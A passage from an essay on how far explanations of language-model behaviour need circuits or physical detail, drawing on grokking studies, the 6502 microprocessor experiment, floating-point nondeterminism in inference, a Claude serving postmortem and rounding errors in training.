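Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to find the parts of an ability without deciding in advance what they were. They trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on each digit of 1,250 sums. When they grouped the digits whose loss had fallen in similar ways, the groups mostly corresponded to positions, such as the thousands digit. No group consisted mainly of digits that needed a carried 1.

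They then divided up the loss further. Training moves a network's weights in many directions at once, and the effect of a small move on the loss for one example is approximately

the sum, over all directions, of (slope of the loss in that direction) × (distance moved in that direction).

The researchers added a correction for the curvature of the loss. If movement in one direction lowers the loss on a digit by 0.3 and movement in another raises it by 0.3, the total stays the same even though the network has changed considerably. They tracked how much movement in each direction changed the loss, using the directions in which the loss curved most sharply. They called a breakthrough hidden if it came after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

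| What the researchers grouped | Highest proportion of carries in any group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51.4% | 0% |
| Contributions of individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Contributions of the chosen directions | 97.3% | 35.5% |

They also applied the method to a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. One group with an apparent breakthrough contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and the model's total loss on these words had fallen smoothly.

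These results are suggestive, but the method leaves researchers a lot of freedom. Grouping examples separately along many directions gives more chances to find a group that is nearly all carries. Kangaslahti and colleagues also discarded examples whose loss rose along a direction, which on average removed nearly half of the digits. They acknowledge that each direction may mix several concepts and that nobody knows which directions are best.

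Researchers can divide any falling loss curve into pieces that fall in steps, so finding steps is weak evidence unless the pieces have something else in common. The carries have something else in common, because the researchers could identify them from the sums without looking at the loss. But a breakthrough on these digits doesn't show that the network stores the carried digit, since narrow rules like those in Llama could help with the same sums.

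### Which quantities do something

A claim that an ability appeared suddenly is incomplete until someone states what was measured and over what period. The "sudden" change that Singh and colleagues reported lasted 200,000 training steps, and would look gradual on a graph of any 100 of those steps.

Suddenness still isn't just a matter of which quantity we choose to measure, because only some quantities affect later training. Test accuracy has no effect, since training never uses the unseen pairs, and Nanda and colleagues' network would have developed the same way if nobody had measured it. The strength of the adding circuit affects later training because once the circuit can answer the training pairs, weight decay can remove the memorised answers without increasing the training loss. The quality of an induction circuit's matching also matters, because it affects how fast the network learns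 to copy.

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) uses such quantities to predict new effects. It compares how much weight a memorising circuit and a general one need to produce equally strong answers. A memorising circuit needs more weight for each additional example, while a general circuit needs the same amount however many examples there are. Memorising should therefore need less weight than generalising when there are fewer training examples than some critical number. The paper predicted that a network that had already grokked would lose its ability to generalise if researchers continued to train it on fewer examples than this. It also predicted that some networks trained on close to the critical number would generalise only partly. Experiments on addition modulo 113 confirmed both predictions.

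This explanation doesn't refer to any specific heads or neurons. It would apply to any pair of circuits with these properties, and it predicted something nobody had designed the networks to do. This supports the view that functional explanations can be complete. A mechanist can reply that the paper cites Nanda and colleagues' analysis as evidence that a separate general circuit exists and strengthens slowly. Without that evidence, "the general circuit" might have been just a name for whatever made the test score rise.

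Krakauer and colleagues would not count every jump with a real internal cause as emergence. They give the example of a program that doesn't work until its last piece is in place, so its performance jumps when that piece is added. The induction circuit resembles such a program, but it also has the kind of short description they require for emergence.

### Finding a steady measure without the circuit

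The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) observes that researchers usually work out a finished mechanism first and then use it to measure progress at earlier checkpoints. This suggests that the measures that show steady progress depend on knowing the circuit, which would strongly support the mechanist's position.

For modular addition, restricted loss and excluded loss depend less on knowing the mechanism than they seem to, because they use only the scores that the network gives to possible answers. Someone who had never examined a neuron could have split the finished network's scores into waves, noticed that five frequencies dominated, and looked for the same frequencies at earlier checkpoints. But this person would have needed a reason to look for waves, and Nanda and colleagues had one because they had found waves throughout the network.

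The reason for choosing a progress measure can also come from the task. Before Nanda and colleagues' work, Boaz Barak and others had used the mathematics of an odd-or-even task to find a progress measure for it. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) adapts restricted and excluded loss to a task in which the right answers form a checkerboard on a 48-by-48 grid. The checkerboard rule determines which part of the scores to keep, so nobody has to find a circuit first. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) reports measures that reveal hidden progress on several tasks without analyzing each task, though it describes them as harder to interpret than measures based on a known algorithm.

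A measure found in this way may track progress without explaining it. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) argues that existing work doesn't adequately explain why a good progress measure captures grokking. For restricted loss, knowing the circuit at least partly explains this, because the measure isolates the circuit's contribution. For induction heads, Singh and colleagues doubt that existing progress measures could have revealed the three parts. They had to know which steps the circuit performs before they could clamp those steps.

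Predicting *when* an ability will appear is a different task, and so far knowing the circuit has not been much help with it. Nanda and colleagues say that their measures can't predict in advance when grokking will happen. Aoyama and colleagues can predict when induction heads will form from two settings that engineers choose before training. If each update uses B sequences of C tokens, the heads begin to form after about

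574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38 tokens.

With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this comes to about 46 million tokens, and doubling the number of sequences raises it to about 71 million. The predictions correlated almost perfectly with the results (r = 0.986) for models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. The formula doesn't describe matching or copying. It also can't be used to predict that a one-layer model will acquire the ability if its keys include the previous token, which Olsson and colleagues could predict because they knew how the two heads work together.

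## When physical detail belongs in the explanation

If finding a circuit can improve a functional explanation, describing the chip that runs the network might seem to improve it further. Like a functional explanation, a circuit diagram leaves out structure that could be added, so the mechanist needs a way to decide how much detail to include.

### A processor running Donkey Kong

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, asked what the usual methods of neuroscience would reveal about a system if researchers had complete physical data on it. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had dissolved the casing in acid, photographed the chip, and mapped 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulation based on this map was accurate enough to start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.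 It gave Jonas and Kording the state of every transistor at every moment.

Engineers already know how this processor works. It reads an instruction from memory, such as one to add the numbers in two registers (small stores inside the processor). A decoder switches on the parts that carry out the instruction, and an arithmetic unit adds the numbers. The processor then stores the result and reads the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether their methods would lead towards this description.

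| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and 186 stopped only one | The 186 do general jobs, such as helping to add, and have no special connection with a game |
| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness | The five that the researchers illustrated have no direct role in setting brightness |
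| Average the activity in each region of the chip | Rhythms that look like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another | Registers affect the accumulator, which is true | In Pitfall, the test missed the accumulator's effect on the registers |
| Summarise all the activity as six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | This reveals little about how the chip processes information |

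The first result shows how easily complete data can mislead. No transistor is specialised for any of the games, because they differ in their programs, which the processor reads from memory. But someone who knew only that disabling a certain transistor stops Donkey Kong might call it the Donkey Kong transistor.

Jonas and Kording conclude that unlimited data would not be enough for neuroscientists to understand the brain. They admit that their tests were limited. The games only started up and nobody played them, and they think disabling transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also say they could have searched for an adder if they had known that processors contain them. Nanda and colleagues did that kind of search when they found waves in a network that does addition and then looked for a procedure that uses them.

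This counts against the idea that a functional account will emerge once the physical description is complete. It doesn't count against mechanists in general, because engineers' understanding of the 6502 includes which area of silicon does which job.

### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Other cases do require physical detail, and many of them involve rounding. Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. In bf16, a 16-bit format that language models often use, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078, and the computer has to round anything in between. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of addition:

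(0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 = 1.0078

(0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 = 1

In the first line, the small numbers add up to 0.0043, which is just enough for the total to round up. In the second, each small number is lost to rounding when the computer adds it to 1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the probabilities of the next token.

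At temperature zero, a model always chooses the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested this with four models in 12 set-ups, using two types of GPU (the chips that run most language models), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. With 16-bit numbers (in the bf16 format), the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, or nearly three problems. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy was the same in every set-up. On an easier set of problems, over 90% of its answers differed somewhere between set-ups in bf16, compared with 2.2% at 32 bits.

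The differences start where two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setup, but under another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once the model writes a different word, it continues from different text, and a long chain of reasoning can end in a different answer. The two models that don't write such long chains varied much less.

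Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order of addition varies because many small processes run at once and may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes this, showing that a GPU gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times, even though many processes run at once. According to the company, answers vary mainly because a server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size affects how the software divides up its sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

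Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the researchers replaced the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch-size explanation, at least on a single type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that the results of such software can still vary between types of GPU, and proposes a method that gives identical results on all of them.

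An explanation of why the model wrote "New York City" rather than "Queens" on a particular occasion has to mention the order of addition. But to explain why these two continuations were candidates and "Paris" was not, we have to look at what the model learned in training.

### Faults in serving Claude

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that run the model.

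1. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour.
2. On 25 August, engineers introduced a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, which are Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an answer in English might suddenly contain a Thai greeting.
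3. In late August, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The fault sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration.

In the case of the compiler fault, the model calculated token probabilities in bf16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Two operations could then give different answers about which token was most probable, and that token sometimes disappeared. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it when they rewrote the code the following August. This exposed a separate fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

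A perfect account of Claude's trained weights would not have explained these answers, because it would have predicted the most probable token, which the compiler fault removed. A functional explanation would also have failed. Someone who saw Thai in an English answer might have guessed that the model mixes up its languages, and could have spent weeks looking for the circuit responsible.

The routing fault is different because "short requests went to servers meant for long ones" describes the serving system functionally, without mentioning arithmetic or chips. It belongs in the explanation because users interact with the whole system, and the network is only one part of it. Anthropic found the faults hard to detect partly because its tests missed them and partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake.

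### Rounding during training

Rounding can also affect what a network learns. Without weight decay, small networks often fail to grok. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this failure to rounding errors in the softmax, the step that turns scores into probabilities.

Let m be how far the right answer's score is ahead of the combined scores of the wrong answers. The loss on a training example is then

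log(1 + e^(−m)).

If m is 17, e^(−m) is about 0.00000004. Adding a number that small to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1, so the computer calculates the loss as log 1, which is zero. The gradient for the right answer's score also becomes zero, so the network stops getting any signal to raise that score. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) calculate in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* that this happens once m passes about 5.5 in bf16, 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic and 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic.

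Prieto and colleagues trained networks to add modulo 113 without weight decay and varied the precision of the softmax. Accuracy on unseen pairs stopped improving when rounding errors set in, which happened earlier at 32 bits than at 64. With few enough training examples, the errors set in before the network had made any progress on unseen pairs, even at 64 bits. The networks did generalise when the researchers replaced the softmax with a function that grows more slowly. That result is weaker evidence about rounding, because the new function also changes the training objective.

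Barron and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the function and changing only how the computer works it out. The usual code and their replacement calculate the gradient for the right answer's score as follows:

usual: 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 1

replacement: −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))

The two expressions are equal in exact arithmetic. But when m is 17, a computer using 32-bit numbers gets 0 from the first and about −0.00000004 from the second. In networks learning a² + b² modulo 97 without weight decay, the two versions did equally well until accuracy on unseen pairs reached 61%. Accuracy then fell to 23% with the usual code and rose to 85% with the replacement. The task, the network's design and the mathematics of its training were the same in both versions, so no description of them could explain this difference.

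However, rounding doesn't explain grokking in general. Prieto and colleagues attribute the delay itself to the part of each update that scales up all the network's scores. Once the network gets every training example right, this scaling can lower its loss without changing any answers, and it would do so even in exact arithmetic. When they removed that part of the update, the networks generalised without the usual delay. With weight decay, Barron and colleagues' networks still grokked after the rounding errors were gone, and did so faster. They also list Nanda and colleagues among the researchers who had already used 64-bit numbers to reduce such errors, so rounding probably didn't cause the three phases that Nanda and colleagues described.

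Rounding explains some sudden changes that researchers had associated with grokking. In some networks, the loss repeatedly shoots up after long flat periods, and accuracy on unseen examples may jump at the same time. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) reports that these spikes disappear with 64-bit numbers, even if only the final scores and the loss are computed with them. Barron and colleagues trace the spikes to a common training method, which divides each gradient by a running average of recent gradient sizes. This average shrinks while rounding sets most gradients to zero. When a few examples start to produce gradients again, the method divides those gradients by a tiny number and changes the weights far too much.

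Small numerical differences can matter in larger models too. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates a model's answers while another updates its weights. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab with an 8-billion-parameter model, the two programs calculated slightly different probabilities, and the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly when both programs gave exactly the same numbers, and also when a mathematical correction was applied for the difference.

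### How far down to go

These cases suggest that physical detail belongs in an explanation if changing it, while the higher-level description stays the same, changes the behaviour being explained. This is the reverse of Woodward's condition for leaving detail out. In the clearest example, Barron and colleagues changed only the order of some arithmetic, and the network learned something different.

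To test whether a physical detail belongs in an explanation, we should change it while keeping the higher-level description the same. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors in the 6502 processor stopped all three games, but this doesn't show that each transistor belongs in an explanation of how the processor runs a game, because disabling one may also break an adder and so change the higher-level description. Jonas and Kording unintentionally ran a better test by simulating the processor on another computer, which replaced the physical parts but left the adders and registers working. The simulation started the games with none of the original silicon, so the silicon doesn't belong in the explanation of how a working 6502 starts them, though it would belong in an explanation of why a damaged one fails.

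The answer also depends on which behaviour is being explained. When Yuan and colleagues let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B choose its tokens partly at random and averaged 16 attempts at each competition problem, its accuracy in bf16 still had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points across set-ups. With 64 attempts, this fell to 0.4. An explanation of how good the model is at mathematics can therefore largely leave out rounding if accuracy is averaged over enough attempts, but an explanation of why it got a particular problem wrong on a particular run may need to include it.

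Even where physical detail matters, an explanation seldom needs all of it. Thinking Machines Lab points out that batch size would affect answers on ordinary processors and TPUs as well as on GPUs. The point at which rounding stops a network from learning depends on how many digits the computer keeps, not on what the chip is made of. These explanations refer to a number format and an order of addition, which very different machines can share, so they leave out physical detail for the same reason that functional explanations do. The compiler fault in Claude was more closely tied to particular hardware, since the same code worked on ordinary processors, but the engineers could still explain it by describing what the compiler did, without measuring voltages.
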